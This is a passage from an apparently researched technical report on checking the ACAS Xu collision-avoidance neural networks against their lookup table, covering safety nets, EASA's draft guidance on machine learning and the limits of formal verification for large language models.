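When the intruder in the example is on the left, the table gives strong right at both ends of the box from 2,000 to 4,000 feet. The network gives weak right at 4,000 feet, so this box fails. In the box from 4,000 to 6,000 feet, the table gives strong right at 4,000 feet and weak right at 6,000 feet, so either advisory is acceptable throughout. The network may therefore advise weak right at 4,100 feet, even though the table gives strong right at the nearest grid point.

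This makes the guarantee looser than exact agreement with the table. In 87% of the boxes, the table has a single advisory, and a network that passes must give that advisory throughout the box. The other 13% contain the boundaries between advisories. If the table has strong left at one corner of a box and strong right at another, the network may give either.

Damour and colleagues first checked the boxes with DeepPoly, a fast bound-propagation tool. Because DeepPoly overestimates the range of a network's outputs, it can prove that a box passes but not that it fails. They then ran the exact solvers Reluplex and Planet on the undecided boxes. For each of three sets of networks, DeepPoly took about 15 minutes and the exact solvers took between 48 and 63 hours. Most of the difficult boxes were ones where the system orders a turn.

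They kept the task manageable by covering only τ = 0 and fixing the ownship's speed at 438 feet per second and the intruder's at 414. That left 304,000 boxes. Letting the speeds vary would have given 121 times as many, or 36.8 million. (The paper prints this number as 36,784 million, apparently because of a decimal comma.)

Damour and colleagues justify the fixed speeds by saying that these speeds are usually the worst case and that slower aircraft get similar advisories. Bak and Tran's simulations give reason to doubt this assumption, since most of the collisions involved a very slow ownship and a very fast intruder. The 304,000 boxes do not include that combination.

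The networks agreed with the table in 95.4% of states when all their layers had the same width, and in 95.8% when the layers narrowed towards the output. These averages are less impressive than they look, because the table's advisory beyond 10,000 feet is clear of conflict 95% of the time, and a network that always gave that advisory would match the table equally often there. Below 5,000 feet, clear of conflict makes up only 15% of the table's advisories, strong left 38% and strong right 36%. The networks were less accurate at shorter distances.

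### How large the 2021 networks were

Christensen and colleagues report that the networks in the 2021 study took up 122 MB and 218 MB, while the safety nets took up 162 kB and 39 kB. The sizes reported for the networks cannot be right for the shapes that Damour and colleagues describe.

Their equal-width network has the same shape as the ones Katz and colleagues verified, so a full set of 45 would take up 2.4 MB. The larger of the two narrowing designs starts with 256 nodes and has 45,381 parameters, so a set of 45 would take up 8.2 MB.

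The 2021 paper also says that the stored boxes take about a tenth as much memory as the networks. The boxes take 162 kB, so the networks would need one or two megabytes. Two of its co-authors give similar sizes elsewhere. Clavière (2020), in *Safety of NN Controlled Systems*, puts the ACAS Xu networks at 2.4 MB, and Pagetti (2023) at 3 MB.

The error may have started in the 2021 paper, whose introduction gives 150 MB as the size of the original 45 networks. A misplaced decimal point could explain the first figure, because the paper counts 23 lookup tables, and 23 networks of the equal-width design would take up 1.22 MB. No correction that simple explains the 218 MB figure.

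The sizes of the nets are also uncertain. The 2021 text gives 974 kB of boxes for the original networks and about 4 kB for each of the two new sets, but the later paper gives 162 kB and 39 kB for the new sets. Each box takes 24 bytes, for two corners with three coordinates each, so 4 kB would mean about 170 failed boxes, and the later figures about 6,800 and 1,600. All three counts are small shares of the 304,000 boxes.

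The original networks did much worse, with about 40,000 failed boxes (13%), possibly because they imitate an older version of the table.

### Running every state through the network

In 2026, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) ran the HCAS and VCAS networks, the open-source stand-ins for ACAS Xu and ACAS Xa, on every grid state and stored each state where a network's answer was wrong. They used no boxes or solvers.

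| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| States per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| States in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Average agreement with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| States in the net (approximate) | 7,500 | 814,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the net | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

(A MiB is about 5% more than a megabyte.)

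Christensen and colleagues first compared networks with two to seven hidden layers and 25 to 200 nodes per layer. Three to five layers of 50 to 100 nodes worked best. ReLU also left fewer errors than two newer activation functions, LeakyReLU and GELU, and the team attributes this to the table's sharp boundaries between advisories.

The VCAS average probably hides large differences between the nine networks. In the comparison, a typical VCAS network had an error rate 10 to 100 times lower than a typical HCAS network, yet the final average is worse for VCAS. A few poor networks may account for most of the 814,000 errors. Christensen and colleagues expect that choosing a separate design for each network would help VCAS most.

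DLR had already worked on the idea in its 2024 paper *Towards Certifiable AI in Aviation*, which won a conference award. DLR's *Award for innovation* (2024) announced an open-source implementation of safety nets. The 2026 paper also calls its implementation the first, but says the earlier work lacked the details needed to reproduce it.

### Why overfitting helps

Memorising the training data, or *overfitting*, harms a network that must also handle other inputs. In the 2026 design, the system rounds every state to the nearest grid point before it consults the net or the network, so it never runs the network between grid points, where the network may behave erratically. The network has trained on all the grid points, so overfitting does no harm. Christensen and colleagues therefore trained each network until it had gone 1,000 passes through the data without improving, and kept the best of five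 such runs. Choosing the best of five on the training data would normally make a network look better than it is, but here the error count covers every input the network will ever receive.

Damour and colleagues also encouraged overfitting, although their system does run the network between grid points. They accepted the risk because the box checks would catch any bad behaviour that overfitting caused there.

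Running every state also has an advantage over a solver's proof. Engineers could do it on the aircraft's own computer, with the software that will fly, so the safety net would cover any errors caused by rounding. On the DLR workstation's processor, one HCAS advisory took 20 millionths of a second and one VCAS advisory took 46, so running all the states would take about 43 seconds for HCAS and 28 minutes for VCAS. An aircraft computer would be slower, but even at a hundredth of the speed, both runs together would take about two days.

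### What the guarantee leaves out

The 2026 guarantee applies only at grid points. HCAS's grid values for the intruder's heading are nine degrees apart, so rounding can change the heading by up to 4.5 degrees. Over 60 seconds at 200 feet per second, a 4.5-degree error moves the intruder's predicted position by about 940 feet, nearly twice the horizontal limit for an NMAC. Rounding can also change distances by up to 4,000 feet at the far end of the range.

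Christensen and colleagues describe the rounding as a deliberate departure from the original tables, which interpolate between grid values. But the prototype that Julian and colleagues compressed also used the scores at the nearest grid point. The table's answer between grid points therefore depends partly on convention, and a guarantee of agreement with the table can be no better than the convention it uses.

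This may matter for approval. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) write that EASA's guidelines require proof that the declared range of operating conditions has no critical gaps. The 2021 boxes cover that space continuously, but only at one value of τ and one pair of speeds. Christensen and colleagues cover every HCAS value of τ, but only as separate points, and leave continuous regions for future work.

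Both designs also guarantee only the best advisory, not the scores that ACAS X averages when its sensors are noisy. Damour and colleagues trained their chosen networks on the scores but compared only the resulting advisories. Christensen and colleagues trained theirs to pick the best advisory and discarded the scores, so their system cannot average them.

HCAS is also much simpler than the real system. The DLR version fixes both speeds at 200 feet per second, while the standard covers 0 to about 1,013. It covers distances up to 56,000 feet, while the standard requires the system to track head-on intruders from about 85,000. It has no vertical advisories, and it uses weak and strong turns where the standard uses turns towards a target direction. Christensen and colleagues estimate that, with grid steps like those of HCAS, the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion states per network, 22,000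 times as many as HCAS.

### A faithful copy of an imperfect table

A system that always agrees with the table is only as safe as the table, which did not prevent every NMAC in simulation. A safety net corrects every difference from the table, so it would also overrule the network in states where the network's choice was better.

Damour and colleagues take the table as the requirement because it is part of a standard that the authorities recognise. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022) extends the same argument to a draft industry standard for machine learning. Using the table as the requirement is reasonable for a replacement part, which has to do what the approved part did, but the safety of the table itself needs separate evidence. As well as checking agreement with the table, Damour and colleagues developed simulation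 tests to compare how the two systems behave in flight.

### What is left for the network to do

Once engineers have compared the network with the table in every state, they know the right advisory for each state and could store those advisories instead of using the network. The network's only remaining purpose in the 2026 design is to save memory.

It is fairer to measure the saving against the HCAS and VCAS tables themselves. Christensen and colleagues measure it against the 4 GiB that a table-based ACAS X needs, but that is a different and much larger system. By their measure, the HCAS system is almost a thousand times smaller and the VCAS system about 18 times smaller.

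| Stored data | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| All scores, at four bytes each | 41 MiB | 1,252 MiB |
| Networks and safety net | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Best advisory only, at one byte per state | 2.05 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

The safety nets are much smaller than the full tables of scores, but they do not return scores. A plain list of the best advisories does the same job in less than half the space for HCAS and less than a sixth for VCAS. The list also needs no training, whereas the safety nets took 77 hours to train for HCAS and 269 for VCAS.

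The list is so compact because the position of each entry already identifies its state. An entry in a safety net also has to record which state it belongs to. If there are $N$ states, the network takes up $S$ bytes, and it is wrong in a fraction $e$ of the states, a net with $k$ bytes per entry beats the list only if

$$S+e\,N\,k<N$$

For VCAS, an entry can therefore take up at most 43 bytes. The DLR version uses about 280 because it stores the entries in a search structure that needs extra memory. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a simpler format with 17 bytes per entry would shrink the whole VCAS system to about 20 MiB, which is smaller than the list. However, the list could also shrink, to 17.4 MiB, because four bits are enough to encode any of the nine advisories. For HCAS, no format would help, because the networks alone are larger than the list.

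The network is more useful in the 2021 design, where it also gives the advisories between grid points and so keeps its smoother boundaries.

For the full ACAS Xu, the network could save much more memory. A list with one byte for each of 1.2 billion states would take up 1.2 GB per network, or 48 GB if the system had 40 networks, as HCAS does. If the networks were as accurate as those for HCAS, each would need a net of about 4.2 million states. At five bytes per entry, enough to hold the state's number and its advisory, the 40 nets would take up about 840 MB, which is less than 2% of the list but more than the 512 MB in the flight management computers that Christensen and colleagues use as their benchmark. The accuracy is a guess, since a network for the full system would have to learn a much more complicated table.

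## What does EASA ask of a neural network, and where do proofs count?

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers for evidence about a network's data, training and final behaviour. It names formal methods, which include the proof tools described above, as possible evidence for two claims, that the network is robust in adverse conditions and that it keeps its properties when engineers convert it for the aircraft's computer. Most of the other evidence it suggests comes from tests and statistics. In September 2026, EASA's rules on AI were still proposals.

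### Why the usual software rules fit badly

Aircraft software normally follows the DO-178C standard. Engineers write requirements for the system, break them down into requirements for each part of the program, and then write the code. For critical software, they must trace each piece of code to a requirement, and their tests must exercise all of the code.

This works well for a rule such as "if the intruder is close on the left, turn right", because a reviewer can find the lines that implement it. An ACAS Xu network has 13,305 weights and constants, and a reviewer cannot trace the value of any one of them to a requirement. The program that runs the network is only a short loop of multiplications, additions and ReLUs. A few test inputs would exercise every line, even if all the weights were replaced with random numbers.

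In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) writes that breaking down requirements may not fully describe what a trained system does. Its behaviour also depends on the data and the learning process.

EASA therefore adds *learning assurance*, a set of planned activities meant to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The trained network must meet its requirements, perform well on new data and withstand disturbances. The older methods still apply to the rest of the system, including the code that runs the network.

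### From research reports to a proposed rule

EASA worked out the approach with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autonomous flight control software. Their first project ended in March 2020 and produced the W-shaped development process described below. The second ran until May 2021 and covered steps the first had left open, such as moving a network onto an aircraft's computer. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the second project.

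EASA then set out detailed objectives in Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Where feasible, it also included "anticipated means of compliance", which are early suggestions for how a developer could meet an objective.

| Document | Date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with Daedalean | 2020 and 2021 | none; the second states that it creates no expectations about future approvals |
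| Concept Paper Issue 02 | March 2024 | guidance, not rules; EASA may refer to it in individual certification projects |
| Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | proposed specifications, not yet in force |
| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | draft guidance, open for comments until 12 August 2026 |

The NPA is the first step towards formal regulation. According to EASA, it responds to the European Union's AI Act, particularly the requirements for high-risk systems. It sets general standards, which a second proposal is to apply to individual areas of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that the second proposal would follow in 2026.

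It had not appeared by 10 September 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments on the first proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses.

An industry standard is also unfinished. EUROCAE and its American partner SAE International set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it, under the numbers ED-324 and ARP6983. By August 2025, the committee had published a statement of concerns and a taxonomy, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Reports with supporting information and worked cases are due in June 2027.

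A company seeking approval for a network today would therefore have to agree with EASA on the evidence for its own project. Issue 02 is the most detailed indication of what EASA would expect, apart from the draft meant to succeed it.

### ACAS Xu in the W-shaped process

Engineers often draw the development of a conventional system as a V. The left side runs down from requirements to code, and the right side runs back up through tests. EASA's version has a second dip in the middle for data and training, which makes it a W. For an ACAS Xu network, the steps would be roughly as follows:

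1. Write the requirements and define the operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions in which the network is meant to work. For the prototype, the ODD consists of the ranges of the seven inputs listed earlier. The requirements must also cover how the system detects an input outside those ranges.
2. Prepare the data and check that they are complete, accurate and representative. Here, the data are the states and scores in the lookup table.
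3. Choose the network's design, the loss and the measures of success before training starts. For ACAS Xu, this would include the six layers of 50 nodes and the asymmetric loss.
4. Train the network, keep a record of the training, and show that the process is reproducible.
5. Verify the trained network against its requirements and on a separate set of test data.
6. Convert the network into software for the aircraft's computer.
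7. Verify the converted network, both alone and as part of the system. An independent check of the data and the learning process then closes the cycle.

ACAS Xu is unusual at the second step. EASA says one way to check completeness is to divide the ODD into boxes and count the data points in each. If the boxes follow the table's grid, the table passes automatically. In most other applications, such as recognising a runway in a photograph, nobody can list all the possible inputs.

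But complete data need not be representative. In representative data, situations appear about as often as they do in operation, whereas the table contains each state exactly once. A rare encounter between a very slow and a very fast aircraft therefore counts as much as a common one in an average error rate over the table, so that average does not measure the error rate in flight.

Overfitting is a possible concern in the fourth step. EASA recommends techniques that discourage a network from memorising its training data, but says they may be unnecessary when there are far more data than parameters. The ACAS Xu table has about 200 states for every parameter in the networks, so memorising the table would be difficult, and it would also be harmless.

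### The objectives for verification

The objectives below are the most relevant to proofs. Those marked LM concern learning, and those marked IMP, implementation. The "inference model" is the converted network that runs on the aircraft. The "AI/ML constituent" is that network plus the conventional software directly around it, which would include a safety net.

| Objective | What the applicant should do | Evidence that EASA suggests |
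|---|---|---|
| LM-04 | "provide quantifiable generalisation bounds" | statistical theory, or a large separate test set |
| LM-10 | "perform requirements-based verification of the trained model behaviour" | tests based on the requirements |
| LM-11 | provide "an analysis on the stability of the learning algorithms" | the effect of changes in the training data or starting weights |
| LM-12 | verify "the stability of the trained model, covering the whole AI/ML constituent ODD" | cases with small input disturbances, such as sensor noise |
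| LM-13 | verify "the robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions" | difficult, out-of-range and adversarial test cases; formal methods |
| IMP-06 | verify that conversion "has not adversely altered the defined model properties" | specific methods, such as formal methods |
| IMP-11 | verify "the inference model behaviour when integrated into the AI/ML constituent" against requirements | tests based on the requirements |

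LM-04 is the hardest to meet with a large network. *Generalisation* means performing as well on new inputs as on the training data. If $E_{\text{in}}$ is the error rate on the training data and $E_{\text{out}}$ the error rate in operation, the generalisation gap is

$$G=|E_{\text{out}}-E_{\text{in}}|$$

A bound states that the gap is smaller than some $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. One classical bound has the form

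$$G<\sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(2n/d)+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated a pattern the model can fit.

A rough calculation shows how weak this bound is. Each ACAS Xu network has about 2.7 million training states. Suppose that $d$ equals the number of parameters in the network, 13,305, which is probably too low for a network with several layers. With 99.9% confidence, the gap is then below 17 percentage points. A network that disagreed with the table in 2% of the training states could still disagree in up to 19% of cases in operation. The formula also assumes that the training data are a random sample, but the ACAS Xu training states form a regular grid.

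EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of data. It suggests using a large separate test set instead, since a bound based on test results does not depend on the network's complexity.

### Where a proof would help

EASA calls formal methods promising for robustness (LM-13), but adds that in current research they seem limited to "local evaluations", meaning small regions of input. It also suggests a more modest use that requires no proof. A solver could search for test inputs that make the network fail, and the developer could add them to the data and retrain.

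The remark about local evaluations is too pessimistic for ACAS Xu, though it was reasonable for large networks in 2024. Property 7 covers every possible input to one network, and the best tools of 2026 can settle it in under two minutes. In 2021, Damour and colleagues also checked 304,000 neighbouring boxes, but only for one pair of speeds.

EASA's wording is stronger for implementation (IMP-06), where it expects that developers will need specific verification methods and gives formal methods as its example. This objective addresses the problem that the network in a proof may differ from the one that runs on the aircraft. For instance, a property proved for the trained network may no longer hold once the developer stores the weights with fewer digits. The developer should list the properties that must still hold after such a change, then check them once it is made.

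The Reluplex properties seem to fit best under requirements-based verification (LM-10), since each states what the network must do throughout a region of inputs. EASA recommends tests for this objective and does not mention proofs. A developer could argue that a proof is stronger because it covers every input in the region, but would have to persuade EASA. For the installed network (IMP-11), EASA describes tests as necessary, so a developer would probably still have to run them in addition to providing a proof.

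For a proof to count, the property must also be a genuine requirement, and Katz and colleagues did not derive their ten properties from the system's requirements. When a requirement arises during development instead, EASA wants developers to justify it and pass it to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole system. Those engineers might reject a property such as number 5, which concerns aircraft that are already too close.

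Local robustness proofs have a similar problem. EASA's stability objective (LM-12) applies to the whole operational design domain (ODD), but the 2017 robustness proofs covered only the regions around five input points for one network.

A developer who relies on a proof must also show that the proof tool is reliable. In aviation this is called *tool qualification*. EASA proposes that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If a safety-related activity relies on unverified output, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

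The same reasoning applies to a verifier such as Marabou, although it is not an AI-based tool. Qualifying a large and frequently updated solver would be difficult, especially as eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 contest gave incorrect results. If the solver produces proof certificates, a developer might only have to qualify the much smaller program that checks them.

### Does exhaustive comparison meet the objectives?

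Christensen and colleagues argue that their safety nets meet these objectives without a proof tool, because the method compares the network with the table in every grid state and corrects every difference. They list 11 objectives that this comparison fulfils or partly addresses, including LM-04, LM-10, LM-12, LM-13 and IMP-11. The list is their own reading of the concept paper, not a finding by EASA.

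Their case is strongest for LM-10. If the network is required to give the table's advisory in every grid state, then checking every grid state verifies that requirement completely, which testing only a sample of them could not do.

For LM-04, Christensen and colleagues say the generalisation gap is exactly zero. This is true only of the complete system, which rounds every input to a grid point and makes no errors there. On their own, the VCAS networks disagree with the table in an average of 2.23% of states, and this share could be higher or lower in flight, where some states are much more common than others. The argument therefore depends on EASA accepting a bound for the network and the safety net together.

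Proposed Issue 03 could make this harder. It splits LM-04 into one objective for setting a bound in advance and another for checking generalisation afterwards. Christensen and colleagues consider the split an advantage because their comparison meets the second objective. But they concede that statistical bounds are still too loose to meet the first for large networks, and they do not show how a safety net would meet that objective.

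The case for stability (LM-12) is weaker. Stability concerns what happens when an input changes slightly, and comparing each state with the table does not measure that. In HCAS, the grid values for heading are nine degrees apart. A heading of 4.4 degrees rounds to 0 and one of 4.6 degrees rounds to 9, so a sensor error of 0.2 degrees can change the advisory. Neither advisory counts as an error in the comparison, because both match the table. Engineers could use the same data to count how often neighbouring states have different advisories, but they would also have to decide how many such changes are acceptable.

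For robustness (LM-13), the comparison covers difficult cases inside the ODD but none outside it. Christensen and colleagues propose detecting out-of-range inputs with a simple check and leaving the response to the rest of the system. This division of work is sensible, but it means the safety net meets only part of the objective.

Christensen and colleagues also depart from EASA's guidance by using the whole table for both training and testing. EASA says that test data for safety-related applications should have no point in common with the training data. An exception would be reasonable because the table contains every input their networks will ever receive, but EASA would have to grant it.

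The evidence does not fully support the claim about the installed network (IMP-11). The objective concerns the version inside the aircraft's system, but Christensen and colleagues ran their system on a workstation, with networks stored in the format of PyTorch, a common machine learning library. Repeating the comparison on the aircraft's own computer would address this.

Learning stability (LM-11) is not on their list, but they trained each design five times and observed how much the results varied. These observations could contribute to the analysis EASA asks for.

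### A limit that better evidence does not remove

Even a network that met every objective might not get approval, because Issue 02 restricts how critical its function can be. Aviation engineers assign each part of a system a development assurance level from A to E, with A for parts whose failure could be catastrophic. EASA says it will initially accept no machine learning components at level A or B, because experience is limited and some methods for the highest levels do not exist yet. For unsupervised learning, which uses training data without correct answers attached, the highest level allowed is D.

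Christensen and colleagues write that a wrong collision-avoidance advisory could lead to a catastrophe. If the safety assessment put the network at level A or B for that reason, EASA would not accept it under Issue 02, however good the evidence.

In a conventional system, engineers can sometimes give a part a lower assurance level because another, independent part guards against its failure. EASA does not allow this reduction inside an AI/ML constituent for now, even if a safety net guards against the network's failure. It plans to review the restriction as it gains experience.

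EASA's requirements also depend on how the aircraft uses the advisories. EASA sorts applications into levels by how much authority the system has. At Level 1, the system assists a person who decides and acts. At Level 2, it can act by itself, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3, it has full authority, with at most remote monitoring.

Christensen and colleagues assume a pilot who judges whether each advisory is safe to follow, which corresponds to Level 1. An unmanned aircraft that follows its advisories automatically would be at Level 2 or 3, depending on whether a remote pilot can intervene in the last minute before a collision. Issue 02 does not cover Level 3, but according to EASA's announcement (2026), the draft of Issue 03 does.

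### EASA's own work on ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu was one of three aviation cases in Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), a research project for EASA that looked for practical ways to meet the learning assurance objectives. The other two cases were transcribing air traffic control speech and finding damage in photographs of aircraft. The French testing laboratory LNE, Airbus Protect and the formal analysis software company Numalis carried out the project from May 2022 to May 2024, with €1.475 million from the European Union.

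The project's slides, presented at an EASA conference (2024), describe how the team adapted the objectives to ACAS Xu. They took the data from the tables in the RTCA standard and divided the ODD into 45 parts, one for each network. The system had to produce an advisory every second, work across the full range of the tables and avoid collisions about as well as the reference system. The team judged generalisation and robustness by how accurately the networks compressed the tables.

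This supports the view that agreement with the table is the natural requirement for such a network. The slides state that they express the project team's views, not necessarily EASA's, so this is not an official endorsement.

The team also used ACAS Xu to test a method for checking whether data are complete and representative. The method uses principal component analysis to reduce data with many variables to a plot with two or three axes, which a complete and representative data set should fill evenly. The ACAS Xu data were complete by design, but they formed regular patterns, with some advisories much more common than others. The presenters asked whether such unbalanced data were representative or even learnable. The result suggests that an uneven plot is poor evidence of missing data.

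For generalisation, the team collected more than a dozen published bounds and tested them on several kinds of network. For robustness, they considered experiments, statistics and formal methods. The slides describe this part as a continuation of ForMuLA, an earlier project in which EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace evaluated the benefits of formal methods. In Issue 02, EASA said it expected MLEAP's results to help refine its suggestions for generalisation and robustness.

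The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has also issued initial guidance, but its policies and verification methods still differ from EASA's. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety gives general principles rather than a long list of numbered objectives. One principle is to treat systems that stop learning before they enter service differently from those that continue to learn. EASA makes a similar distinction in Issue 02, which excludes networks that learn in operation. The joint standard from EUROCAE and SAE could bring the two approaches closer, and the committee presented its work at an FAA meeting in August 2025.

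### Which kinds of AI the guidance covers

Issue 02 covers only machine learning, including deep neural networks, although EASA uses a very broad definition of AI for its long-term plans. Most of the objectives are for supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the correct answer, as it does in the ACAS Xu table. The issue also includes a first set of objectives for unsupervised learning. EASA deferred reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, to the next issue.

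The objectives are also written for a system with a specific job. A developer must state the intended function, define the ODD, derive requirements from both and verify the model against them. For ACAS Xu, seven ranges and a table are enough to do this. Without a defined function and ODD, a developer could not judge whether the data were complete or the model stable.

Issue 02 contains very little about language models. EASA places generative AI based on large language models in the category of hybrid AI, which combines several techniques, and says it will consider them there. Hybrid AI is part of EASA's long-term plan but outside the scope of Issue 02, so the objectives described here were not written for language models. Proposed Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic. According to Ryan, the programme for EASA's September 2026 conference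 included language models as a subject of research.

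## Why could these networks be verified, and do the same reasons hold for general-purpose models?

Researchers could verify the ACAS Xu networks partly because the networks are small, but mainly because their task is narrow and precisely defined. Most of the reasons do not hold for a large language model, which writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Faster computers and better algorithms may narrow the differences in scale, but they would not solve the problem that nobody knows how to write down what a proof about a language model should establish.

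| What helped | ACAS Xu network | Large language model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | five physical quantities | any text | kind |
| Size | 300 nodes | millions of nodes or more | scale |
| Reference answers | a table covering every grid state | none for most requests | kind |
| Properties | inequalities | mostly descriptions in words | kind |
| Outputs | five advisories | tens of thousands of tokens at each step | scale for one token, kind for a whole reply |
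| Weights | fixed | usually fixed within a version | scale |
| Consequences | equations of motion | effects on people, organisations and software | mostly kind |

### Inputs with a physical meaning

The networks' inputs are physical quantities such as distance, and any value between two distances is also a distance. A solver can therefore treat a range of encounters as one region, and an engineer can say what that region means. The networks also have only five inputs, which keeps the number of regions manageable when a solver splits the ranges.

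Having few inputs seems to make a network easier to verify, even when the network is large. One benchmark in the 2026 verification contest has networks with two inputs and up to 67 million parameters. Ladner and colleagues report that alpha-beta-CROWN solved all 32 of its checks, although the networks' special structure and many zero weights make them easier to verify than their size suggests. Another benchmark has networks with five inputs and up to 68 million parameters that generate images and then evaluate them. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved 20 of its 21 checks, but each check covered only a small range of inputs.

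Text has no such ranges. Each token in a model's vocabulary has a number, but tokens with neighbouring numbers need not have related meanings. A vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows $V^n$ texts of $n$ tokens. OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which gives about $10^{47}$ texts of ten tokens and $10^{470}$ texts of 100.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model would have to try every text in the worst case. A proof can avoid this if a short rule describes the permitted texts and the verifier can reason about the rule instead of each text. That might work for a form that accepts only dates. The set of all texts in an open conversation is also easy to describe, but no known rule separates harmless requests from harmful ones.

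### How much does size matter?

Verification is NP-complete, so the worst case gets much harder as the number of ReLUs grows. But the contest results show that the number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a particular check is.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Solved by alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 100% |
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 100% |
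| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 80% |

The last three benchmarks test the local robustness of networks that classify photographs. Each check considers small changes to the pixels of one photograph, so a proof does not apply to any other photograph.

VGGNet-16 is by far the largest network in the table, yet alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of these properties allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most of the network's behaviour almost fixed. The CIFAR-100 checks are harder partly because the team that proposed them removed the images that a simple method could verify.

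A harder benchmark uses six image classifiers trained to be robust and easy to verify. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved 38 of the benchmark's 60 checks, or 63%. This understates what the tool can do with such networks, because it had already failed to solve 18 of the 60 in trials of 1,000 seconds each. It solved 95% of the 60,000 checks in those trials, which used the same networks.

Training a network this way reduces its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the classifiers trained to withstand changes of 2 out of 255 brightness steps label 84–85% of images correctly. Accuracy falls to 57–58% for those trained to withstand 8 steps. A developer who needs a capable model may not accept that loss.

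Memory also limits verification, because the usual tools keep a network's weights and the coefficients of its bounds on one GPU. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) computed bounds for a network with one very wide hidden layer and about a billion weights. The weights take up 4 GB, but the calculation needed 27 GB. Splitting it between two GPUs halved the memory needed on each.

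In deeper networks, this way of splitting the work made the bounds much looser. Dividing only the storage of the weights gave identical bounds and reduced peak memory by 34–39%. When the verifier also split the problem into cases, the slopes it had to store for every node became the main limit. More hardware can ease these engineering problems, but enough memory for a billion weights does not by itself produce a useful proof, because bounds tend to loosen from layer to layer.

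### What researchers have proved about transformers

Large language models are *transformers*, networks built around *attention*, a mechanism that determines how much the calculation for one token draws on each of the others. Attention multiplies values that all depend on the input, so fixing the state of every ReLU no longer leaves a linear program.

These products also make simple bounds looser. Suppose two values both equal $x$, which lies between −1 and 1. Their product is $x^2$, which is never negative, but bounding each value separately gives a lower bound of −1 because the separate ranges don't record that the values are equal.

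*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses polynomials to track such products. It studies small shifts in a text's *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) instead rebuilds a model so that a solver can handle part of it. These results are among the largest for transformers so far.

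| Model | Parameters | What stays the same or is correct | Successes | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers in VNN-COMP | about 70,000 | the label of an image when pixels change by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 | proof |
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 124 million in the whole model | the token that receives the most attention | 70% | proof |
| GPT-2 small, whole model | 124 million | the next token | 20 of 50 | relies on a sampled error estimate |
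| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 355 million in the whole model | the token that receives the most attention | 41% | relies on a sampled error estimate |
| Rebuilt model the size of GPT-2 small | about the same as GPT-2 small | the choice between two closing quotation marks | 1,280 of 1,280 | exact proof |

The figure for vision transformers comes from alpha-beta-CROWN. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but this is weak evidence. The benchmark leaves out images with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed, and ACT gave incorrect results on two other benchmarks, including ACAS Xu.

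Zhang and colleagues first compared GPT-2's preferred next token with only the other leading candidates, 20 tokens in all. It stayed ahead on 45 of 50 inputs. When they added the rest of the vocabulary, it stayed ahead on only 20 of the 50 inputs, mainly because their bound for the remaining tokens is loose.

The method approximates the network with linear formulas, estimates the error by sampling, and doubles that estimate for safety. Searches for counterexamples found none in 450 tests on two models. This is good evidence that the results are right, but it is not a proof in the sense used for ACAS Xu, because the true error could still be larger than the doubled estimate.

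The shifts are also only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so none of them turns one token into another. Each result therefore covers a continuous region of embeddings but only one text.

The method can still reveal differences in stability that a single run would miss. Earlier research had identified two attention heads in GPT-2's first layer that appear to detect repeated words. (A head is one of several attention calculations that run side by side in a layer.) Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences with a repeated name. At the smallest shift, the main target was provably stable in all 60 sentences for one head but in only one sentence for the other.

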